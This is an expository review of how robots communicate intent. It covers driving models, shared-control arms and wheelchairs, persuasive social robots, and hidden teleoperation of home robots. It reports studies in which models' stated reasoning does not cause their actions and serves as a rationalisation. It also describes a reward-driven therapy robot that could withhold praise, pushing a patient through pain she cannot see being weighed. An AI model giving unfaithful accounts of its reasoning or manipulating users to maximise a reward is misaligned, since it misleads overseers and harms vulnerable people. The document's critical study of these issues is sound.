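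A driving model's words can still be a poor guide to where the car goes. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) checked whether models whose text stated a move to the left or right ended up on that side. They also rewrote the stated decision or deleted the text, and measured how far the planned path shifted. The percentages below give this shift relative to the shift caused by blanking the cameras, after subtracting the effect of a harmless rewording.

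| Model | Ended on the stated side | Shift after rewriting the decision | Shift after deleting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 19% | under 1% |

AutoVLA's text predicted its direction well, yet rewriting the decision changed its path less than deleting the text did. Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive to the rewritten decision, but its text predicted its direction no better than chance. This contrast may come partly from the kinds of statement the models make. Alpamayo's text often describes a small "nudge" within its lane, and on a bend, following the road could easily take the car in the opposite direction. A bedside arm also moves very differently from a car, so these percentages do not apply to care robots.

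The distinction between words that match a robot's movement and words that cause it applies here too. A patient only needs the words to match, but a supervisor who wants to correct the robot by changing its text needs the text to cause the movement. A match without causation is also fragile, because the text and the movement may agree only while the scene resembles the training data.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that agreement between text and action is not enough, because a controller can compute its action one way and produce matching text another way, which makes the text a rationalisation. They call reasoning "functional" if it improves performance and "faithful" if it reflects how the controller actually chose the action. When they compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes, further training often improved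 the driving even where the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) similarly reports that Alpamayo models still planned mostly sensible paths when their reasoning had turned into nonsense, which means that the text does not explain the driving.

### Tying the words to the movement

The most direct way to make a robot's statement match its action is to plan the movement first and generate the statement from that plan. For simple facts such as the target, the side of approach and the moment of contact, a template filled in from the plan is enough, and it prevents a language model from inventing details. The statement will match the action only if the arm follows the plan.

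*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that a robot's stated plan may not match what drives its actions. The researchers built a controller with a planner that set target positions and an executor that produced the movements. When they erased the targets, the robot succeeded about as often as before, because the executor could generate the right movements from the images and the instruction. A sentence based on the plan would have described something the executor largely did not use. The researchers then fed the target into every layer of the executor and trained it not to bypass the plan. After that, erasing the targets lowered success on long simulated tasks by 7.4 percentage points, which shows that the executor was using them. With the targets intact, the changes raised success on these tasks from 91.0% to 96.2%.

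A second approach checks the movement against the words before the robot acts. The system by Wu and colleagues generates ten possible movements for each written step, simulates how each would end, and uses a vision-language model to check whether the result fulfils the step. The robot carries out the first movement that passes. The system succeeded 94 to 97% of the time on familiar tasks and 45% of the time with an unfamiliar background and camera angle, where it was still more than 17 percentage points ahead of the next-best method. Checking ten candidates took about a third of a second, which is short compared with the time it takes to speak a sentence.

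However, the checker can be wrong about fine contact between gripper and object, and it can only select from the movements on offer. It also receives only the first image of the task and the predicted final one. These two images would not show whether an arm delivering the right cup had passed through the patient's face on the way. At a bedside, ordinary software would also have to check the whole path for distance, speed and force. The experiments ran in a simulator that could predict outcomes almost perfectly, but a real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a digital copy of the room to make these predictions.

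Training can also bring a robot's stated reasoning closer to its actions. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to check whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the chosen manoeuvre and path fit the justification. Rewarding a driving model for consistency raised its score by 4% over a method that only compared reasoning with action, and by 18% over training for accurate paths alone. The model also responded 1.6 times as well to rare, artificially altered scenes. They acknowledge that passing all these checks is necessary for faithful reasoning but does not prove it. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) argues that reasoning should shape how a controller learns to act rather than serve as "verbal decoration".

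Finally, a true statement of intent becomes false when the plan changes, so the robot has to announce the change. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested such announcements for changes that the user requests. When someone says "go slower near my arm", a language model in the paper's system, BRIDGE, writes both the adjustment to the path and a short confirmation. Eighteen older adults used BRIDGE in three assistive tasks and rated the robot as significantly more transparent and interactive than a version that made the same kinds of changes without replying.

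The sentence and the adjustment can disagree even when they are written together. For example, BRIDGE limits the arm's speed, so if a user asks for more speed when the arm is already at the limit, "I'll go faster" would be untrue. The software can avoid this by applying the limits first and basing the confirmation on the result. More importantly for safety, if the user says something unclear, such as "this doesn't feel good", BRIDGE asks what they mean and leaves the planned movement unchanged. A robot pressing on someone's skin should reduce the pressure before it asks.

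Changes the robot makes on its own are harder to announce, because learned controllers revise their movements faster than anyone can speak. On Xie and colleagues' real robot, each planned segment lasted at most 1.07 seconds, so a three-second sentence would span about three segments. Letting the robot reason and move at the same time is faster, but its written reasoning can lag behind its movements. *Fast ECoT* (2025) tested this by making a controller act after only part of its reasoning and comparing that action with its final one. The action generally depended less on the reasoning when the two ran in parallel.

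The robot cannot narrate every correction to its movement, but it can announce a goal and a few limits that hold for several seconds, such as "I'm bringing the cup, and I'll stay above the blanket." Separate software can stop the arm if it heads for another object or drops too low. If the robot needs to change the goal or break one of the limits, it should stop, say so, and give the patient time to object before it moves again. If the designers cannot enforce such a statement in software, the robot should say something more general, such as "I'm about to move my arm," rather than give details that may be false.

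## Robots that share control with the person they assist

Someone with little arm movement can steer a robot arm with a joystick, but the work is slow because the arm can move in more ways than the joystick can control at once. The user must keep switching modes, for example from moving the gripper sideways to turning it. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, note that people with motor impairments often cannot manage the more complex input devices that would avoid this switching. A fully autonomous arm would save users the effort, but the paper cites research in which people felt less in control of an autonomous robot and less stressed once they could steer it themselves.

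In shared control, the user gives rough commands, the software estimates what the user is trying to reach, and the robot adds its own command in that direction. Because the robot has no goal of its own, all it can announce is its guess about the user's goal.

### How the two commands are blended

The usual rule is a weighted average:

u = (1 − a)·u_user + a·u_robot

- u_user is the velocity the user commands, such as 2 cm/s to the right.
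- u_robot is the velocity that would take the robot towards the goal it considers most likely.
- a is the robot's share of control. At 0 the user steers alone, and at 1 the robot does.
- u is the velocity the motors carry out.

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) calls this linear blend a de facto standard outside wheelchair research, and *BlenDAgger* (2026) still uses it. Choosing a value for a is the hard part. According to *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022), the right value depends on the task, the user's skill, intention and preferences, and the robot's uncertainty. Instead of blending, some systems give full control to either the user or the robot at any given moment, which *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) calls control switching.

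The software estimates the user's goal by assigning a probability to each candidate. It updates these probabilities, called its belief, with Bayes' rule after every command. If a user who wants the left cup is twice as likely to push left as one who wants the right cup, a push to the left doubles the odds of the left cup over the right. In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) update the belief only on the user's commands. Otherwise the robot could treat its own movement as evidence for its guess.

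### Why the robot has to show its guess

Mullen and colleagues distinguish a robot's intent from its inference. A robot shows its intent by revealing where it is about to put a cup. To show its inference, it must also reveal which other places it rates as likely and its level of confidence, so that the user knows whether to keep steering.

A robot that guesses the user's goal without showing its guess causes trouble even when it is right, because the user can't tell that it has understood and keeps steering. If the guess is wrong, the user may not find out until the robot has clearly gone off course. By then the user is pushing one way while the robot goes another, which feels like a loss of control. Zolotas and Demiris (2020), in *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality*, write that such mismatches often bewilder or frustrate users. A wrong guess can be more serious with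 a wheelchair than with a robotic arm, because the arm can put the wrong cup back, while the wheelchair carries its user through the wrong doorway.

### Two cups

Suppose a table has a cup of water on the right, a cup of hot tea on the left, and a jug in front of them. The user wants the water but first steers left to get around the jug. Steering left is more consistent with reaching for the tea, so the robot's confidence that the user wants the tea rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

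The robot's share of control rises too. With the rule and settings from *Legible Shared Autonomy*, it is

a = 0.4 + 0.4 × c × n

Here c grows from 0 to 1 as confidence rises from 0.6 to 1, and n grows from 0 to 1 as the gripper approaches the guessed goal. At a confidence of 0.8, c is 0.5.

The table shows what happens if the user pushes right at 2 cm/s while the robot's command is 2 cm/s to the left. It assumes that the software favours the tea when the two cups are tied.

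| Moment | Confidence in tea | Robot's share a | Resulting sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 cm/s right |
| Partway (n = 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.5 | none |
| Close to the tea (n = 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 cm/s left |

Without a signal, nothing seems wrong during the detour, because the user's input and the robot's assistance both point left. The user notices the problem only on turning right, when the arm goes straight on or drifts the wrong way, and may blame the joystick or their own hand. A push of more than 1.3 cm/s would have overcome the robot's pull at the start, but near the tea it takes more than 3 cm/s, which someone with a weak hand may not manage. Continued pushing to the right will lower the robot's confidence that the user wants the tea, but the gripper is already beside a hot drink.

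In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the robot takes full control when the user releases the joystick. This is convenient if the robot has guessed the user's goal correctly, but a user who lets go to stop the arm could instead send it toward the goal the robot guessed. It would be safer for the arm to stop on release unless the user has confirmed the goal.

A display that reads "tea 50%, water 50%" shows the user from the start that the robot has not decided. When the reading changes to "tea 80%", they can see the mistake while still going round the jug, and push right or press stop before the arm resists them. A plain box around the most likely cup would also show the wrong guess, but it would look the same at 51% and 80%, so the user would not know how strongly the robot was about to pull.

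### Showing the guess through movement

*Legible Shared Autonomy* conveys the guess without a display. Thirty times a second, the software compares possible directions close to the direct line to the guessed goal and picks the one with the highest score:

score = λL + Q

Q is higher the closer the step brings the robot to the goal. L is the logarithm of how many times as likely the step is from a user heading for the guessed goal as from one heading for the alternative most easily confused with it. A step that is equally likely for either cup has an L of 0, and one that is four times as likely for the tea has an L of 1.39. The weight λ sets how much clarity counts, and at 0 the robot gives ordinary assistance. Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility formula scores a whole path, but this one scores a single step because the user's next action cannot be known in advance.

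The robot's changing share of control is supposed to convey its confidence about the goal, since it pulls harder when its confidence is higher. The paper describes control below the confidence threshold as "full user control", but its settings still give the robot 40% of the control there.

In a simulation, 20 people used a thumbstick to steer a dot towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. Each person completed five trials at each of three values of λ. Each trial paused halfway so that participants could say whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. Participants rated the robot in separate trials afterwards.

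| | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the inferred target correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness (1–10) | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration (1–10) | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With ordinary assistance, people identified the robot's guess barely more often than chance. Both legible versions also significantly reduced how hard people pushed the stick. Raising λ from 5 to 10 brought little further benefit, and some participants found the strongest version too assertive.

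Another 15 people used a game controller to steer a real six-jointed arm to one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, with five trials at λ = 0 and five at λ = 1. Legible motion raised the average intuitiveness rating from 5.08 to 8.25 and the collaboration rating from 5.28 to 8.17. Average joystick input fell by 27%, but the task took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9), so total input fell by only about 18%. The researchers did not pause the real arm to ask people about its guess because stopping it could have been risky, so the results do not show whether people could tell which box the robot had inferred.

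Neither experiment tested whether people can sense the robot's confidence. Every condition used the same rule for sharing control, and nobody asked participants how sure the robot seemed. The paper does not mention any motor impairments among the participants, although the research is meant to help people with such impairments.

The most important safety gap is that the researchers did not directly test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. They acknowledge that clear, forceful assistance could make such a mistake more obvious but also harder to ignore. In the tea example, the arm's visible swing to the left would help the user notice the mistake, but its growing share of control would weaken the user's correction. A designer could separate these effects by making the movement clear first and increasing the arm's share of control only after the user has had time to object.

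### Displays for robot arms

Before the arm has moved far, a display can show the robot's guess about which object the person wants. Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, gave 27 people an augmented-reality headset and had them pick up objects with a robot arm. One group saw no visual aid, another saw a sphere around the object the robot had guessed, and a third saw the sphere and images of the gripper along its planned path. Everyone used three levels of assistance, set to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99.

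People who saw both the goal and the path kept their hands off the controls for 58% of the movement, compared with 33% for people with no visual aid. They also rated the robot as more predictable (3.15 out of 5, compared with 2.22). The sphere alone made no significant difference to either measure. Usability ratings did not differ significantly.

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), showing people only the robot's inferred goal helped them control it. Twenty-five people used a joystick-controlled arm to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling. The robot's guess was communicated in four ways: a tablet that highlighted the inferred object, a tablet that showed every candidate with its confidence score, and spoken versions of both. With all four, the guess was correct for more of the time and changed less often than with silent assistance. The inference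 software was the same throughout, so the improvement came from how people steered. Adding the confidence scores gave no significant further benefit.

These findings can both be right because the studies measured different things. A user only needs to know the robot's goal to correct a wrong guess, but may also want to see its route before giving up control. Brooks and Szafir also had only about nine people per group, so they could have missed a modest effect of the sphere.

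Detailed speech bothered people most. The robot would announce that it was 60% confident about the bottle and 40% about the cup while the user was still steering and the numbers were changing. One participant called it "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". Nobody preferred detailed speech for the shelving task, and only 8% did for sorting. Some people liked hearing a single word when the robot's guess changed, because they could keep watching the arm. The detailed screen was the favourite for shelving (52%), but in the more cluttered sorting task only 16% chose it and 48% preferred the plain highlight. The highlight in the sorting task was the only display that significantly raised trust.

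A display also changes what the user's commands mean. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) reports that people gave less input when they could see the robot's belief as percentages, in an online study with 25 participants and an in-person one with 10. The researchers then changed the software to treat letting go as a sign that the displayed guess is right and continued steering as a sign that it is wrong. A second in-person study suggested that this worked better than either a display or learning alone. But a user may also let go because of fatigue or a muscle spasm, or while looking away, and the robot should not treat that as agreement.

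Mullen and colleagues added a wristband to the headset display for users who look away. When the robot is unsure, the band squeezes the wrist and vibrates to suggest which direction of input would be most informative, such as up or down when the choice is between two shelves. People with another task to do spent less time attending to the robot with both kinds of feedback than with only one, and they taught it their goal more efficiently.

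### Displays for wheelchairs

*CoNav Chair* (2025) reports that, in a test with 21 people without impairments, a powered wheelchair was easier to use with shared control than with manual or fully autonomous driving. It is less clear whether displaying the chair's intentions helps.

*Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance* (Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris, 2018) tested a wheelchair that follows the joystick until it predicts a collision, then replaces the user's command with a similar but safer one. The chair does not try to infer the user's destination. A headset showed one arrow for the user's command and another for the corrected one, a predicted path on the floor, markers on obstacles and a rear-view camera image. Sixteen able-bodied people drove a course four times, either with these visuals or with a blank headset.

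The group with visuals took longer in every round, including the fourth, when nobody had visuals. They may have been slower drivers, or the display may have hindered their learning. Their comments suggest some reasons why the display didn't help. Many did not know whether to match the corrected arrow or only take note of it, and some rarely noticed the path on the floor because the headset covered only a small part of their view. They rated the path 2.4 out of 5 and the rear-view image 4.1. The rear-view image let them reverse with less head turning, which would help someone with a stiff neck, but it showed the surroundings rather than what the chair was going to do.

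In a later wheelchair experiment with a headset and eye tracking, Zolotas and Demiris found that visual explanations helped people recover faster after the chair behaved unexpectedly. A display could therefore be worth having for moments when the chair's movement conflicts with what the user wants, even if it slows ordinary driving. Total driving time would not show that benefit.

Goldau and colleagues provide rare evidence from potential users of such robots. At a rehabilitation trade fair in Düsseldorf, 24 wheelchair users aged 19 to 68 used a robot arm to move objects from a shelf to a basket. All but one had limited or no arm and hand function. The software suggested a likely direction of movement, and the user could either move the arm that way or switch to another direction. If the suggestion was wrong, the user had to switch, but the software did not pull the arm off course.

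All the participants completed the task after a short training session, using head movements, a joystick or large buttons. The study did not compare this method with silent blending, and the software was given the objects' locations in advance. The researchers also had to exclude people who could not see the display in the smart glasses or whose headrests got in the way. Some wheelchair users would therefore need to see the robot's prediction on a separate screen or in the movement of the arm.

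## What a social robot is for and on whose behalf it acts

A robot arm under shared control has to infer what its user wants, whereas a social robot often starts with what somebody else wants the user to do, such as exercise, take a tablet or drink less. A social robot can harm people without moving, by persuading them to do something that hurts them or by making them think help is coming when nobody is listening. Its intent therefore includes a persuasive aim, which is what it is set up to get a person to do or feel. A therapist, relative, clinic or manufacturer may have chosen that aim.

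People who deal with a social robot need to know that it is a machine, what it is trying to get them to do, who receives what it records, and whether a person is operating it remotely. *Socially Assistive Robots as Decision Makers* (Nault, Bettosi and colleagues, 2023) proposed a workshop on part of this problem, namely how assistive robots communicate their role and the intentions behind their decisions.

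### Why the robot stopped saying "well done"

Suppose a woman recovering from a stroke practises sorting beakers with her weaker hand while a robot counts and encourages her. Then the robot raises the target from 10 beakers to 15 and stops praising her. Her therapist may have planned this because she is improving. The software may have stopped the praise because she has worked longer when the robot was quiet. Or the camera may have lost track of her hand. If she wrongly assumes that the therapist ordered the change, she may work through shoulder pain that the therapist would want to hear about. If she thinks the silence means she is doing badly, she may give up.

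Software that adjusts a robot's manner to get results already exists. *Communicating Complex Decisions in Robot-Assisted Therapy* (Bettosi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a stroke rehabilitation robot that varied its distance from the patient, its speed and what it said to suit introverts and extroverts. It used reinforcement learning, which finds by trial and error the behaviour that earns the highest reward. The reward was the patient's performance on the task.

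The reward determines what the robot tries to get from the patient. Suppose the woman sorts 12 beakers and rates her pain at 2 out of 10 when the robot praises her, but sorts 15 and rates her pain at 5 when it doesn't. If the reward counts only beakers, withholding praise scores higher, 15 to 12. If the designers subtract 2 from the reward for each point of pain, praise scores higher, 8 to 5. Subtracting anything more than 1 would make the robot praise her. She cannot see the penalty, and the robot sounds equally friendly whatever it is.

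She needs the reason in words she can act on: "You finished ten easily this week, so your therapist's plan moves you to fifteen. I'll be quieter while you try. Stop if your shoulder hurts." She then knows who made the decision, that the robot's quietness is not a criticism, and when to ignore the target. If the software made the change by itself, the robot should say so, because she may reasonably trust her therapist's judgement more than a program's.

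Her therapist needs to know what the software is rewarded for, what it has tried with her and how she responded. Otherwise the therapist may mistake the jump from 12 beakers to 15 for recovery, when the patient was only putting up with more pain, and set the next target too high. Bettosi and colleagues suggest decision models that let people trace the sequence of events behind a choice. They also point out that human therapists routinely justify their decisions and answer patients' concerns. Their paper is an argument and a list of design questions, so it does not test whether a robot's explanations have the same effect as a therapist's.

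Family members matter most when the therapist is away. In an interview with Tech Briefs, the neuroscientist Philipp Kellmeyer imagines a patient in a rural area with too few therapists. A therapist works alongside the robot for a few sessions, then leaves it to run the strenuous exercises, perhaps joining once or twice a week. On the other days, the patient's husband may be the only other person in the room. He needs to know what the exercises are for, what the robot cannot judge, such as dizziness, and whom to call. If he thinks the robot has gone quiet because his wife is slacking, he may urge her on at the wrong moment. He does not need to see her scores unless she wants him to.

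Companion robots can have mixed aims too. The HRI Value Compass web page *Privacy*, which draws on a literature review and focus groups, lists a design for a robot that keeps people company when they drink alone and is also meant to moderate their drinking. A user who knows only that the robot is there to keep him company might take its cheerfulness as encouragement to keep drinking.

### A machine that seems to care

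In 2010 a group of British researchers drafted five principles for people who design, sell and use robots. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) published them online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues published them formally in *Principles of Robotics* (2016). Under the fourth principle, designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. The group worried that once someone is attached to a companion robot, its manufacturer could claim that the robot has needs or desires and charge the owner or the family for meeting them.

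In rehabilitation, the harm may be physical. A patient who believes that the robot is disappointed in her may do another ten repetitions to cheer it up. Someone with dementia may tell a robot that she feels faint and then wait, because she is sure that a robot that sounds so concerned will fetch someone.

Under this principle, Boden and colleagues consider it permissible, and sometimes even desirable, for a robot to give an impression of real intelligence, as long as anyone who owns or interacts with the robot can find out what it really is and "perhaps" what it was made to do. They compare this to lifting the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*. They found this principle the hardest of the five to phrase, and they left open how to achieve it in practice, which could involve, for example, a visible barcode on every robot or a register that describes what each robot does.

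A barcode would help a daughter who can scan it with her phone, but not a mother who does not remember there is anything to look up. The principle protects the mother only if someone else looks it up for her, or if the designers never let the robot claim to have feelings.

*Vulnerable users* (2017), a critique of the fourth principle, questions whether the principle correctly describes what robots are and how people relate to them. The second doubt seems more serious for safety. A patient can know that a robot is a machine and still not want to let it down. She can also know this without understanding why it is asking for five more beakers. The part of the principle after "perhaps" may be the most useful to her.

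### Who hears about it afterwards

People can wrongly assume that a conversation with a robot is private, or that someone is listening. A patient who thinks it is private may mention that she has been skipping her tablets, then start hiding her symptoms when she learns that her daughter received a summary. It is more dangerous for a patient to think a nurse is listening, because she may tell the robot that her chest feels tight and do nothing else, although nobody will read the record until Monday. A robot therefore has to make clear whether anyone is listening now and who can access the recordings later.

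Boden and colleagues discuss a care robot that collects information about a vulnerable person around the clock and sends it to a hospital. They accept that this can be useful but want designers to weigh it against the person's privacy and right to control their own life, including the right to refuse treatment. They also say the data should be kept only for a limited time. All of this requires disclosure, since a patient can't refuse something she doesn't know about.

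The conflict is sharper when the user is a child. HRI Value Compass notes that sharing what a child tells a robot can improve the support the child gets, but can also damage the child's sense that their conversations are private. A robot that says "you can tell me anything" and then reports to the parents is deceiving the child, even if the parents approve. A robot that says "If you tell me that someone is hurting you, I'll tell your nurse" is less inviting, but the child can rely on what it says. Experts in the focus groups also said that some users do not want others to know they use a robot, which is a good reason not to send reports to relatives by default.

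### Who is moving the robot

A person may be controlling a robot that seems to act by itself. Bettosi and colleagues describe a robot running coach that therapists controlled at first. The software learned from their choices and later made its own. A runner who did not know this could mistake the therapist's judgement for the robot's and keep trusting the robot after the therapist had stopped controlling it.

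People can also be wrong about whether an unseen operator is watching or controlling a robot. A man who would not undress in front of a stranger may undress in front of a robot, unaware that an operator is watching. A woman who has seen a robot carry a cup safely under remote control may ask it to bring hot tea when it is working on its own. Someone who believes an operator is always watching may not press the alarm after a fall.

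People watching a robot often cannot tell whether it is remote-controlled. In *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, Nakajima (2026) showed 12 short robot videos to each of 9,341 people in six countries. Without any label, people judged correctly whether a video contained remote-controlled behaviour 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. They recognised remote control in 65% of the videos that had it, but also reported it in 55% of the videos that did not.

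Other participants saw the videos with a text that stated when a robot was remotely controlled and pointed out visible clues. The text raised accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points, to about 55%, and the whole gain came from the remote-controlled videos. This effect is surprisingly small for such a direct statement, perhaps because many people did not read or believe it. Some of the benefit lasted when the same people later watched videos without labels, as they were 2.8 points better than the others at recognising remote control.

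The labels also reduced how often people overestimated where a robot could do its task, by 1.6 percentage points from 43.5%, but the effect disappeared once the labels were gone. All the real footage came from the Robotics & AI Institute, where Nakajima worked, and survey respondents may pay less attention than people with a robot in their kitchen. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a small written notice.

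### What 1X says about remote sessions

NEO, a humanoid home robot that costs $20,000, includes remote operation as part of the product. The American company 1X opened orders for it on 28 October 2025. The accompanying statement, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich's *NEO Home Robot* (2025), describes it as a robot that "automates everyday chores". According to the company's product page, *NEO*, the robot works autonomously by default. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert", an employee who guides it remotely while it learns.

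Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech news report, describes how a remote expert operates the robot in an owner's home. The owner books a session and has to grant the expert access by voice or phone. The expert, who works in the United States, wears a virtual-reality headset, sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, and controls its movements. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms that the robot may not enter.

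Smartmania points out the limits of both measures. Blurring a face does not hide the letters on the table. A robot that is not allowed to enter the bathroom cannot clean it, even when it is working alone.

All of this consent comes from the owner, who may not be the person in front of the cameras. A daughter could order a NEO for her father and approve a session from her office, letting a stranger watch him through the robot's cameras without his knowledge. Visitors have not agreed to anything, as a lawyer's article on Mondaq points out. Owners can also steer the robot from anywhere with the app and a headset, so the unseen operator may be a relative rather than an employee.

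The robot signals to people in the room that an expert is connected by changing the colour of the glowing rings where its ears would be. The rings turn blue, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. On its product page, 1X describes the rings as showing the robot's "state and status (battery, attention, etc.)" and does not mention remote sessions there. Nobody can tell from a blue ring alone that a person in another city is watching, and most people misunderstood even the simpler white pulse that Schreiter and colleagues tested. A spoken sentence would be clearer: "Someone from 1X is operating me and can see this room." The robot should announce its operator this way even when the operator is a family member, and repeat the announcement whenever somebody new comes in.

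1X has been open about wanting the data. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, called it a "social contract" and told The Wall Street Journal, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," according to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025). In its FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X says that it does not sell the data or use it to profile owners, and that owners "can always opt out". The opt-out wording implies that sharing is the default.

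1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers names, payments and web browsing, but does not mention the robot's cameras or microphones. It applies mainly to the website, so the company may set out the rules for the robot elsewhere. A buyer who read only this policy would not learn who can see the robot's footage or how long 1X keeps it.

It is unclear how much of the work the operators do. The article on Mondaq says NEO ships at "roughly 60-70% autonomy" and that humans supply the rest, but gives no source. The Jerusalem Post reports that Børnich admitted human operators would do most of the work at first, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. In an early press trial, according to Smartmania, a person controlled every movement. There was also little customer use to measure. Oitzman, an editor at The Robot Report, wrote that 1X was using its production line to supply research and its own home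 tests, with public deliveries due to start in 2026.

The percentage also means little unless we know what it is a percentage of. Suppose a robot does nine chores alone in two minutes each, and an operator then uses it to fold laundry for 42 minutes. The robot did 90% of the chores by itself but was autonomous for only 30% of the hour. 1X could clear this up by publishing both numbers from its session logs. For a person in the room, however, any average matters less than whether an operator is connected at that moment.

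Some companies have said less than 1X about human control of their robots. Smartmania reports that Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at an event in October 2024 while people controlled part of the robots' behavior. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, did not mention this on stage.

### Whether openness spoils the effect

Leaving aside what the law requires, there is a serious argument for telling patients less. HRI Value Compass notes that revealing too much about a robot's workings or limits may make it less effective, especially in therapy or when people confide in it. Praise may lose its value if the patient knows that a program controls how often it is given. Human therapists don't tell patients every time they use encouragement as a technique. A lonely man may enjoy a robot's company less if it keeps reminding him that it feels nothing. Boden and colleagues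 themselves hope that robots will comfort people who cannot keep a pet, and that comfort depends partly on an illusion.

One argument against deception is that it probably works best on young children and people with dementia, who are also least able to recognize it, object to it or notice when it starts to serve someone else. The same warm voice that can persuade a patient to stand up and walk can also persuade her family to renew a subscription. A patient who later discovers the deception may stop trusting the robot, even when it gives her important information, and perhaps the therapist too.

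Experiments have not settled how differently people behave when they know a person is operating the robot. Researchers often hide the operator on purpose, which is called the Wizard of Oz method. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (2026), people talked to a robot about three topics for five minutes each. The researchers kept the operator out of sight, told participants between conversations that they were changing the robot system, and revealed the operator only at the end. These precautions suggest that researchers expect people to behave differently if they know. But none of the participants knew about the operator during the conversations, so the study cannot show how large the difference would be.

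Bettosi and colleagues cite a project in which a partly autonomous robot did as well as conventional human-led therapy for children with autism. This suggests that robots can help in therapy, but it doesn't show that they help because the children misunderstand them. Nakajima found that even an explicit label changed few people's minds about what they were seeing. If the same is true in therapy, openness may weaken the effect less than critics fear, but it would also leave patients less informed than its supporters hope. A trial could test this by giving two groups of patients the same robot, explaining to only one group how it uses praise, and comparing their progress, pain and attendance over several months.

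Until someone runs such a trial, it seems reasonable to treat the robot's technique differently from its purpose. A patient can agree in advance that the robot will sometimes withhold praise without telling her each time, much as people in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are getting the drug. Withholding praise can then keep most of whatever effect it has. But she cannot give that kind of agreement unless she has been told what the robot is trying to achieve, who receives the recordings and whether a person is operating it. Telling her these facts would not reveal when the robot will next praise her.

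A patient with advanced dementia may be unable to consent to this. A relative or therapist then has to decide for her, and needs all the information she would have needed. They should also watch how she responds, because a robot may use exactly the same words to calm her before a wash as to keep her sorting beakers when she is tired.

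## How much a robot should reveal, and when

A patient can learn in a few sentences before the first session what a robot is for and on whose behalf it acts. Once the robot starts working, its software detects objects, changes its path and revises its estimates many times a second, which produces far more information than anyone could take in.

If the robot communicates none of this, people have to guess, and they may be overconfident in their guesses, as in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues. But communicating everything can distract people, as the spoken percentages distracted the joystick users studied by Belsare and colleagues, or teach them to stop listening. The designer therefore has to choose what the robot reveals and when.

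### What, when and how

Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, break this choice into three parts. The first is what to communicate. They base it on situation awareness, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's term for how well someone grasps what is going on around them. It has three levels, and a robot can support each one with different information:

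- *Perceiving:* the robot's current state, such as an alert that it has a fault.
- *Understanding:* its goals and reasons, such as a driving assistant's explanation of why it is helping more in bad weather.
- *Projecting ahead:* its next actions and their likely results, such as a cleaning robot's path drawn on the floor.

The second part is when to communicate, which depends on whether a message is operational, tactical or strategic. Chiossi and colleagues proposed the same levels for factory robots. The third part is whether to communicate through sight, hearing or touch. For example, a delivery drone that beeps as it descends is using sound to send people nearby an operational message about its current state.

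Li and colleagues recommend giving reasons and plans to people who are new to a task, and less detail to those who know it well. They also suggest revealing more during planning than during movement. They say the robot should stop adding information once it no longer helps people trust the robot appropriately. This advice is sensible, but they do not test it, and they give no way to find that point except by trial.

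Their advice to send information about the current state at once and hold back projections until the person has a quiet moment needs an exception. A message that a spoon is on its way to someone's mouth is a projection, but it can't wait. The deadline for a message should depend on how soon the person has to act, whatever the message's level.

People may also not take in what a robot discloses, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest tracking people's gaze and giving more detail when their awareness drops. However, gaze doesn't show whether a woman looking at a bowl has understood that it is hot.

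### Soup at noon

In an invented example, a home robot brings hot soup to a woman in an armchair.

| Time | What the robot does | What it communicates | Type of message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waits near the chair | "Your daughter planned soup for noon. It'll be hot. Shall I bring it?" | Understanding, strategic, speech |
| 12:01 | Heats the soup in the kitchen | A steady light, for anyone who walks in | Perceiving, operational, light |
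| 12:05 | Carries the bowl down the hall | A lit path on the floor and a soft tone | Projecting, tactical, light and sound |
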